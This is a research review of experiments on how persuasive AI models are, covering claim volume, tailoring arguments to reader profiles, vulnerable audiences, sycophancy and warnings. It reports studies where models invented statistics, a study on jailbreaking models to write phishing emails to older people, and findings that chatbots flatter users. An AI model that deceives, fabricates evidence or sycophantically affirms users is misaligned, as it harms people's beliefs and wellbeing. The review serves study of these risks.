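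| AI models | 6 | None | About 13 |

The human debaters included four world champions and chose the issues themselves, and the best performer in each skilled group won £1,000. None of them, judged individually, reliably beat the models. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which was not significant.

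Hackenburg and colleagues closed the gap by holding the models to the debaters' speed and length. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced nearly 300 words in under a second. Under the debaters' limits, the models were exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People said they had learned less and found the arguments weaker. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them also fell, but only by about half as much.

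This suggests that models are more persuasive than humans mainly because they make more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and models. But nobody varied the number of claims on its own. Slowing the model also gave people more time to think of objections, which could have mattered too.

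It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. Or a model that makes 37 claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular reader, in which case making many claims could partly replace a profile of that reader.

Accuracy seemed to matter little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

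That seems to conflict with the truth constraint making GPT-4o so much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The subject probably explains the difference. A model held to the truth can find plenty to say on either side of a policy debate, but little to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. If so, readers accept a false claim about as readily as a true one, and accuracy matters to the persuader mostly because requiring it leaves the model with fewer claims to use.

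The amount of text a model writes can't fully explain its persuasiveness either. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4o wrote about 50% more words per conversation than the version without safeguards had in the first, but was no more persuasive. However, this compares the number of words rather than the number of claims, and the two models differed in other ways.

The models' advantage also held when small amounts of real money were involved. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, so here too it relied on information.

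### Believers, personas and time

Costello and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone who rated their theory at 75 or above, or 25 or below, so their experiments don't show whether a model can convert a firm sceptic or harden a firm believer. The policy experiments did include people who disagreed with the position at the start, and models persuaded nearly half of them. But someone who mildly opposes a policy they have seldom thought about is very different from someone who has been sure for years that the moon landing was real.

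None of the three groups tested a persona either, beyond the confident expert that Costello and colleagues used throughout. To measure what a persona such as a retired plumber or a school nurse adds, researchers would have to compare the same argument with and without it. The result on speed suggests that a persona could even make the model less persuasive. People rated the models as more human when they wrote short, slow messages, and a model that replies with 300 polished words in under a second will not pass for a plumber for long. A model posing as a person may therefore have to give up the volume of text that made it more persuasive than a champion debater, though it would still be about as persuasive as one.

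Participants in these studies also spent little time with a persuader on any one subject, typically 5 to 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

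Politeness or inattention can't easily explain the small effect that remained, since people had little reason to keep up an answer for months to please a researcher. But most of the change had faded. A persuader who wanted it to last would probably have to keep talking to the person, as a companion chatbot or a patient fraudster does, and none of these studies included a second conversation designed to build on the first. Repetition might maintain or strengthen the belief, but it would also give people more chances to grow bored, ask a friend, or catch the model contradicting itself. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not test, and people are most likely to come back every day in those settings.

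## Does tailoring the argument to the reader make it more persuasive?

A model can change people's views without knowing anything about them. Some early experiments found evidence that writing a different argument for each reader, based on their profile, works better than giving everyone the same good argument, but in the largest one, tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

### When tailoring should help

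Suppose half of the residents with new water meters are parents who worry about health, and the other half care more about privacy. The health argument moves the parents by 9 points and the others by 6. The privacy argument moves the parents by 3 points and the others by 7.

If everyone gets the health argument, the average change is 7.5 points. Giving each resident the argument that suits them raises the average to 8, but only if the persuader never mistakes one kind of resident for the other. If the persuader guesses right 80% of the time, the average drops to 7.3, which is worse than not tailoring. The persuader has to guess right more than about 86% of the time for tailoring to do better than giving everyone the health argument.

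Tailoring adds little persuasion here because the health argument works fairly well on everyone. It would add more if each argument persuaded only the residents it suited, and nothing if every resident responded best to the same argument. The persuader could also put both arguments in one message, which doesn't require a profile of each resident.

Researchers have used "tailored" to mean several things. A model may have a reader's demographic details, such as age and party, and infer what such a person cares about. It may have a personality trait or the reader's stated reasons for their current view. Or it may target a belief that the view depends on. For example, a resident who trusts the meters because a laboratory tested them might change their mind if they learned that the manufacturer paid the laboratory, whatever their age or personality.

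Most experiments have tailored arguments to demographics or personality, which are easy to collect but reveal little about why someone holds a view. In their study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differences in how tailoring is defined explain some of the conflict between results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalization helps most and by how much, because a persuader with a profile of the reader can do everything that a persuader without one can, and more. This is true of an ideal persuader, who would ignore the profile when it didn't help, but a model told to use a profile will probably use it anyway, so tailoring can make an argument worse.

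### Early signs of a gain

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for people with particular personalities, moral outlooks or motivations. The instructions were simple, such as asking for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant benefit from matching the message to the person. Extraverts and people open to new experiences tended to prefer the adverts written for them, while agreeable people did not.

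In most of these tests, participants judged messages written for different kinds of people. An extravert might prefer the advert for extraverts because it appeals to them, or because the one for introverts puts them off. Showing that tailoring adds anything requires a comparison with a general advert, which Matz and colleagues made only in their last study, with 297 people. ChatGPT wrote an advert for each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a general one. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was not significant.

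The contrast between the two products makes sense, because a model can sell Rome to one person as nightlife and to another as art, but a shoe gives it fewer qualities to emphasize. It is also unclear how much people would actually have paid. In an earlier study, in which each participant saw only one version of an advert, matching the advert to the reader raised its ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate.

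Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied the use of personal data to fit political adverts to an individual or a small group. They used a program to score adverts by how much they would appeal to people who are open to new experiences, then asked British participants to rate how persuasive the adverts were. Two studies, with 440 and 804 people, used real Facebook adverts. Two more, with about 800 people each, used versions rewritten by GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

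People rated an advert as less persuasive the further its openness score was from their own. For ChatGPT's versions, each standard deviation of distance lowered the rating by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. For GPT-3's versions, the effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Simchon and colleagues called the effects "rather small" but argued that they could matter in a close election. They estimated that correcting a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the adverts. However, they counted people as persuaded if they rated the advert above the midpoint of the scale, and people could do that without changing their opinion of the policy or their vote.

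These findings fit older research on matching messages to people's motives. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. Squaring that figure suggests that matching accounts for about 3% of the variation in how persuasive people find a message. Three later studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), again found that adverts matched to personality were more persuasive.

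In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of 900 Americans before and after a live debate with either another person or GPT-4 on subjects such as school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had a profile of the person it was debating, the odds that the person would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile. This figure combines the effect of using a model with the effect of tailoring. GPT-4 without a profile raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing one result by the other (1.812 by 1.219) suggests that the profile alone raised the odds by about 49%. If 30% of people would otherwise have reached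 a given level of agreement, that increase would raise the share to about 39%. This would be a substantial gain, but the difference between GPT-4 with and without a profile was only just significant (P = 0.04).

The profile did not help human debaters, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it. How it helped GPT-4 is unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored replies, and they suspect it raised different issues when it had the profile. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument carefully. A model that can write several paragraphs can try many arguments at once.

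### Larger tests of political opinion

The early results are now mostly of historical interest, because they came from models several generations old and larger experiments soon complicated them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested 200-word messages by GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. Participants read a general message, a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, a message tailored to incorrect facts about them, or, in the control group, no message.

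Averaged over four policy issues, the general messages moved people by 6.20 points compared with the control group, the correctly tailored messages by 4.83, and the messages tailored to the wrong person by 3.12. The difference between the general and correctly tailored messages was not significant overall, but the tailored messages did significantly worse on two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO. On digital privacy, the correctly and wrongly tailored messages had almost the same effect (8.02 and 8.03 points). Tailoring to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring to one.

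Tailoring may have replaced an argument that worked on most people with a weaker one that suited the profile, as in the water-meter example. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. After critics warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it did not rule out AI improving personalized persuasion. They had tested one model with one set of instructions.

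Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in a general message, a message tailored to the person's demographic and political details, or one of two kinds of conversation. Most approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring was not clearly more persuasive. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points.

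The tailored messages may not have offered people different reasons. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the main argument of each text, the summaries for the different approaches overlapped heavily. The researchers wanted this overlap so they could isolate the effect of presentation. They therefore mostly tested the equivalent of giving every resident the same health argument in different words, rather than giving one resident a health argument and another a privacy argument.

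The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers tailored arguments in three ways: they gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and nine further personal details, or trained a reward model to use the same information when choosing between replies. On average, tailoring made the model 0.43 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

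Other changes had much larger effects:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, closed models | 0.63 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Using GPT-4o in conversation, not a fixed message | 2.94 |
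| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Researchers tested eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, or presenting a case in terms of the audience's own moral values, did significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That is a bad sign for tailoring, because appealing to a reader's existing values is one of the main reasons a persuader would want a profile of the reader.

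Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so personal information added about as much as one and a half extra claims. This comparison is rough because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies rather than the number of claims. But it suggests that a persuader with a limited budget should pay for a model that makes many claims before buying data about readers. A persuader who already has the data may still use it, since adding it to a model's instructions costs almost nothing.

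| Study | Participants | Basis of the tailoring | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | 297 | One personality trait | A general advert | A gain for a trip, none detected for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT study | About 800 | Openness to experience | Poorly matched adverts | Slightly higher ratings |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without them | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement |
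| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine facts | A general message | No gain detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 | Demographics and politics | A general message | No gain detected |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine details | The same approach without them | A gain of 0.43 points |

### Why the results differ

The political experiments are more consistent than they look, because a true gain of 0.43 points would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, and probably for Hackenburg and Margetts too. Kobi Hackenburg led both that second study and *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, so the similar finding from Argyle's separate group makes it less likely that one team's methods explain the result.

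The larger gains come mainly from studies that measured how persuasive people found adverts. Rating an advert as persuasive is easier than changing one's mind about immigration, and a reader can enjoy an advert that flatters their personality without believing it any more. The appeal of a weekend in Rome is also partly a matter of taste, so people have different good reasons to go, whereas the strongest facts in a policy debate may be strong for nearly everyone.

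The debates run by Salvi and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they measured opinions and compared GPT-4 with and without a profile. The result only narrowly reached significance, so it could be a fluke. Or the choice of argument could have mattered more than usual because the replies were short. If so, tailoring would matter more in a text message or a social media comment than in a long conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring 200-word messages, but 200 words leave room for several arguments.

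In a conversation, the effect of giving a chatbot a profile also understates the effect of tailoring. If someone says that they distrust the water company, the chatbot can tailor its argument to that even without a profile. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, both versions of the model could adapt to what people said, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of knowing about someone in advance. Costello and colleagues used every participant's own account of a conspiracy theory, so their experiments can't show how much that account contributed.

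### A profile plus invented statistics

A persuader who is willing to lie can also tailor the lies to the reader. The closest test of this is a small study, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), in which 33 people each took part in six exchanges on subjects such as space tourism and internet access. In four of them, GPT-4o-mini debated the participant with no special strategy, with permission to invent statistics, with the person's demographic details and personality scores, or with a "mixed" strategy that combined the profile and invented statistics. In the other two, participants read a fixed argument by a human or by the model.

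| Exchange | Share who moved toward the argument |
|---|---|
| Mixed debate | 51.0% |
| Fixed argument by the model | 45.9% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 43.5% |
| Plain debate | 42.7% |
| Debate with a profile | 34.0% |
| Fixed argument by a human | 32.1% |

The paper highlights the 51% for the mixed debate and the 32% for the human text. Among the 33 participants, the difference is about six people. Each figure has a margin of error of 16 or 17 percentage points, so the ranges overlap widely. If each person had seen only one version, the study would have needed about 105 people per version to reliably detect a gap that large.

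Even a much larger experiment with this design could not show what tailoring added. In the mixed debate, unlike in the human text, a model exchanged messages with the reader and used a profile and invented evidence. Three copies of the model also planned each reply together in private, whereas the other debates used only one copy. The model's fixed argument moved nearly as many people as the mixed debate did, without a profile or a conversation. To separate these factors, researchers would have to vary the profile and the invented statistics independently while keeping the planning and the conversation the same.

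Giving the model only the profile seemed to make it less persuasive, though this difference is also within the margin of error. Timm and colleagues noticed that the model with a profile used much of its reply to empathize and restate the person's opinion, which left less space for facts. They think the mixed strategy did better because planning helped the model focus on one or two traits and then invent statistics that would matter to that person. This is plausible, since some of the untailored statistics were badly chosen. In one debate, the model tried to win over a supporter of climate regulation by citing what the rules would cost companies.

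Invented evidence alone may not make an argument much more persuasive, either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that a large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Neither study shows whether a false statistic works better when the model tailors it to a reader's particular worry.

### Do different groups move in parallel?

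The political scientist Alexander Coppock has given a more general reason to expect little from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts summarize this line of research as showing that people who respond to a persuasive political message tend to move in similar ways, whatever their demographic traits. If supporters of one party rate a policy at 70 out of 100 and supporters of another rate it at 30, a good argument might move them to 74 and 34. The same argument would have worked equally well on both groups, even though they would still disagree as much as before.

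If groups' views move in parallel, the argument that works best on one group will usually work best on the others, so a persuader can find that argument and send it to everyone. This is a serious objection to the idea that people need reasons matched to their identity. Parallel movement also fits poorly with the idea that directional goals dominate political reasoning, because if they did, people would resist arguments for the other side much more than arguments for their own.

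However, an argument can shift two groups equally even when people within each group respond very differently. Both parties in the town might contain the same mix of worried parents and privacy enthusiasts. Each argument would then move the two parties by the same amount, even though it worked much better on some residents than on others. In that case, tailoring arguments to each resident's reasons could succeed even though tailoring them to each party would fail.

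Different groups don't always respond to the same message in the same way. Hackenburg and Margetts describe work by Tappin and colleagues, who found that microtargeting by demographic and political traits could beat other strategies, though the advantage depended on the issue. Timm and colleagues report that microtargeting was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. Tappin and colleagues tested messages on people first, then used machine learning to choose which message to show to whom, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to a reader from a short profile. A persuader may therefore gain more from measuring how people respond than from asking a language model to predict it.

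Coppock's finding may not apply to messages with author personas. According to Argyle and colleagues, information persuades people in this way only when there are no strong cues about which group the speaker belongs to, and their own messages contained no explicit cues of this kind. A resident who ignores an anonymous message about water meters might listen to a retired plumber from the same street, and experiments with anonymous text can't rule that out.

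*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a rare test of matching the speaker to the reader. The researchers had GPT-4 write messages as a Democrat or a Republican. They showed these to 4,955 Americans, along with messages by GPT-4 without a persona and by professional political consultants. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deporting illegal immigrants, and the claim that American elections are rigged.

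Overall, messages with a persona from the reader's own party were no more persuasive than messages without a persona. They did slightly better when supporting a position and slightly worse when opposing one, but neither difference was significant. But the persona's party mattered on two of the three subjects. Messages claiming that elections are rigged moved people 4.26 points further when the persona shared their party than when it belonged to the other one. For messages against vaccine mandates, the difference was 3.69 points.

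In arguments against vaccine mandates, a persona from the reader's party was no more persuasive than GPT-4 with no persona, so the gap between the matching and opposing personas came from the opposing one doing badly. On rigged elections, the matching persona beat the version with no persona by 2.55 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A persuader may therefore gain more by avoiding a persona the reader dislikes than by adopting one that resembles the reader.

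The study was also a weak test of identity, because the personas adopted their party's language and beliefs but never named the party. Participants identified it correctly just 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misrepresented partisans or reduced them to stereotypes. A persona that said outright "I've voted Republican all my life" might have had a stronger effect, or it might have annoyed readers who found it fake.

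None of these experiments tried to threaten the reader's identity. Saying that nobody has tracked children living beside this water meter over time could make a reader worry about radio waves. Saying that only a careless parent would accept the meter also makes rejecting it a way to remain a good parent. Theories of motivated reasoning predict that the second message would change how people treat evidence as well as what they conclude. Coppock's finding is not evidence for or against that prediction.

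### When the model remembers

A model can learn little about what matters to someone from a single exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links longer, more personal conversations with AI systems to people being more easily persuaded by what the systems write. This doesn't establish that tailoring is the cause, because a conversation can be personal without the argument being tailored, and people who already find a chatbot convincing may choose to talk to it for longer.

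Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalization by having 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received a summary of earlier conversations for some participants and, for others, a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. A control group talked to a model with no memory. People in the two personalized groups clearly noticed that the model had information about them.

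This knowledge did not make them feel closer to the model or see it as more competent. Those feelings grew over the week in all three groups, so they seem to come from repeated contact. After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The model that used past conversations had none yet that day, only instructions to personalize its replies. This suggests that the manner of personalizing may have put people off more than the information did.

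People in all three groups became more willing to take advice over the week. Willingness rose faster in the questionnaire group than in the control group, closing roughly half of the initial gap. Akbulut and colleagues think that a model that seems to know someone too soon may come across as intrusive, and that people get used to it. A persuader who reveals a detailed profile in the first message could therefore do worse than one who waits.

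The model that remembered past conversations may have had another advantage. The rate at which people told it about themselves rose faster over the five days than in the control group, although the average difference over the week was not quite significant. In a task after the final session, they also seemed more willing to accept its plausible suggestions, but no more willing to accept impossible ones.

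The model in this study was giving advice, and nobody had told it what people should end up believing. But a persuader would need the same kind of extra disclosures to tailor an argument to more than demographics. If someone spends a week explaining to the model why they no longer trust their sister, it learns far more about their reasons than it could from their age, party or extraversion score.

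## Which audiences are vulnerable, and what protects them?

People can be vulnerable to a persuader in three ways. They may be more susceptible, meaning the same message changes their beliefs more. They may be more exposed, meaning more such messages reach them. Or the same change of belief may do them more harm.

Susceptibility, exposure and potential loss don't always go together. Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to promote a worthless investment, and each conversation raises students' confidence in it by 10 points but pensioners' by only 4. The students are more susceptible, but the fraudsters contact pensioners five times as often because pensioners have savings, and a pensioner who invests may lose the money they live on. Teaching people to doubt chatbots might help the students most, while a bank that delays large payments might do more for the pensioners.

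Persuasion experiments mostly measure susceptibility, because the researchers decide who sees a message and try to make sure that nobody comes to harm.

### Who moved more

Costello and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted how far a model could move someone's belief in a conspiracy theory. They pooled their four experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that examines many characteristics at once. For each person, it estimated a "swing", the rise in belief after hearing the case for the theory plus the fall after hearing the case against it. The swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

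| Characteristic | Link with the size of the swing |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust |
| Frequent use of AI | 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of use |
| Education | 1.6 points smaller for each standard deviation, barely significant |
| Gender | Somewhat larger for women, mainly because the case against a theory moved them further |
| Age, race, politics, religiosity | No reliable link |

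A large swing could mean that someone is gullible or that they readily accept good evidence against a theory. The analysis also doesn't show why frequent users changed their views less. They may have learned where chatbots go wrong, or people who are hard to persuade may feel more comfortable using them. Frequent users were less susceptible in these experiments, but a company or insider controlling a chatbot can reach them most often.

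The swing also differed between theories. It was 38.7 points for the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. That gap is much larger than the difference associated with one standard deviation of trust in AI, so a persuader's choice of claim may matter more than their choice of audience.

The result for age is informative because participants in the first two experiments were about 59 on average. But they came from an online survey marketplace, used a desktop or laptop computer, and had to pass attention checks, so the samples probably included few people with dementia or an acute mental illness. The researchers also deliberately excluded firm believers. Age may matter a great deal among people who are too unwell to take online surveys, even if it makes little difference among those who can take them.

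Vulnerability may also depend on where people live. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in India, Britain and the United States. They found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. No country was the most susceptible on every measure. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a view they already leaned toward, but more likely to sign a petition, ask to consult an adviser or give up part of their bonus.

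These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much the model contributed. The policies and bonuses also differed between countries. The results are a good reason not to apply British or American figures to other countries, but they don't identify a vulnerable population.

A much smaller study, *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025), compared demographic groups directly. Rural, urban, female, male, young and older people judged true and false claims after reading model-written arguments for and against each one. Rural, female and older participants were less accurate than urban, male and young ones. However, only two people from each group read the arguments, while two more judged the claims without them, so one careless reader could have reversed a result. The paper is also inconsistent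 about age, since it later lists older people among the more accurate. Even a reliable gap in accuracy would not show that a group was more susceptible, because its members could have been less accurate before they read the arguments and been swayed no more than anyone else.

### Older people, children and people in distress

The evidence on people usually considered vulnerable is thinner, and much of it consists of cases, interviews and consultations rather than experiments.

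*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of older people. Researchers sent one to three model-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to join a study about emails. Some clicked on the links, which took them to a page explaining the study, so model-written text can deceive some older people. But all the volunteers were older, so we can't tell whether younger people would have done better, and people who click on a link may still not send money.

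LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about scams in which AI imitates a relative, often a grandchild, who urgently needs money. Participants said they often relied on people they trusted to help them detect scams. If so, living alone could be a greater risk than being old, because an isolated person has nobody to ask. However, this evidence is self-reported, and the study did not test whether asking a relative works.

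The evidence on fraud comes mainly from cases. The fake lawyers in Cambodia that the FBI warned about targeted older people in particular. This shows that older people were more exposed to the fraud, but not necessarily more susceptible to it, since fraudsters may choose them for their savings.

The large experiments on political persuasion and conspiracy theories recruited adults, so their results may not hold for children. Children could be more susceptible because they have had less time to learn which sources deserve trust. They also control less money and can't vote, so a persuader might do them more harm through beliefs about their bodies or their families than about policy.

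Much of the public concern is about companion chatbots and mental health chatbots. These came up repeatedly in a consultation that drew 547 responses, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence. It also examined a database of 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from media coverage, but many of the summaries were too brief to classify reliably. Researchers can use such sources to identify harms they ought to study, but not to determine how common those harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

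### Chatbots that agree

A chatbot can strengthen a user's belief just by agreeing with it, even when nobody set out to persuade the user. Researchers call this sycophancy. Suppose a resident who already distrusts the water meters asks a chatbot whether the worry is reasonable. If the chatbot says that it is and praises the resident for asking, the resident may become more certain that something is wrong with the meters.

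*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares how models and people respond to accounts of personal conflicts. When human readers had not sided with the writer, models still affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a hypothetical dilemma and a reply that either affirmed their actions or reflected the human consensus. In the other, they recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. As the title indicates, affirmation made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more inclined to depend on AI.

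If the human consensus went against the participant, some of that difference could have come from hearing criticism rather than agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison. The researchers gave an affirming chatbot and a neutral one the same instructions on tone and style. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and two of the studies added a chatbot that challenged the user. Over time, the affirming chatbot made contact with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

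That finding suggests how an agreeable chatbot could make an isolated person more vulnerable. If friends begin to seem like hard work, the person may spend more time with the chatbot and less with anyone who might contradict it. They would then be more exposed to its influence, even if they were no more susceptible to it. But people can find company tiring without withdrawing from it, so this effect is possible but not demonstrated.

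Sycophancy may also harden opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues whose title states that sycophantic AI "increases attitude extremity and overconfidence". If that is right, a persuader might be able to harden a group's beliefs without writing any arguments, by finding people who already hold those beliefs and giving them a chatbot that agrees with them.

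The greatest danger may be to someone who is developing a delusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which a sycophantic chatbot could help maintain a belief, and notes that it is consistent with cognitive models of delusion. A person who thinks the neighbours are sending signals through the water meter needs somebody to doubt it, which an agreeable chatbot won't do. However, the connection is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on people with delusions. A person who is already becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot because friends have stopped listening, in which case a case report could easily mistake the chatbot use for a cause of the illness when it was a symptom.

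### Warning people beforehand

A short warning can make AI political persuasion less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was close to neutral. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively.

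The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take worked no better than the general warning alone. Knowing that a persuader could have an aim may therefore matter more to people than knowing exactly what it is.

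The 48% may understate how much persuasion the warnings prevented. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever they hear in between. Because the model argued against nearly everyone's starting view, this tendency probably explains some of the change in the group without a warning, and no warning could have prevented that part.

The warnings did not significantly lower trust in AI generally, which is encouraging because people who distrusted all chatbots would also lose the benefit of honest ones. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning made people resist accurate information, and they suggest it may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

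Participants also read the warning just before the conversation and knew that they were talking to a model. A persuader would be unlikely to give a warning, and someone who believes they are talking to a human has no reason to remember one about chatbots. An isolated person who talks to the same companion chatbot every day might read the warning once and soon forget it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes a review that also supports informing people in advance. The review, by the International Panel on the Information Environment, found that brief explanations and reminders shown before misleading content made it seem less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. This finding is about how credible the content seemed, not what people did afterwards.

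### When suspicion protects a false belief

Suspicion can also keep people from accepting the truth. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They then had ChatGPT try to change the participants' minds, with instructions to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that developers had trained ChatGPT on data skewed toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

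Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest message. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A message saying only that ChatGPT might have some bias, which its developers were trying to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less. Suggesting that the chatbot favoured the other side seems to have reduced persuasion more than admitting that it was imperfect.

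The strongest message made ChatGPT's correction less effective, although ChatGPT still changed the minds of many people who saw it. The transcripts suggest a reason. These people wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had stopped paying attention. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, because people who had a reason to resist the conclusion worked harder to find arguments against it.

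A persuader could exploit this by telling followers that any chatbot that disagrees with them works for their opponents. The followers would then be harder to correct and might feel they were the ones thinking critically. Advice to distrust AI therefore protects people only if it makes them more suspicious of bad arguments than of good ones, and neither experiment compared the two.

### Correcting rumours within days

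In the first days after a shocking event, people hear rumours before there is much evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model could still reduce belief in them. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The results cover 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held, or leaned toward, a conspiracy theory about the event.

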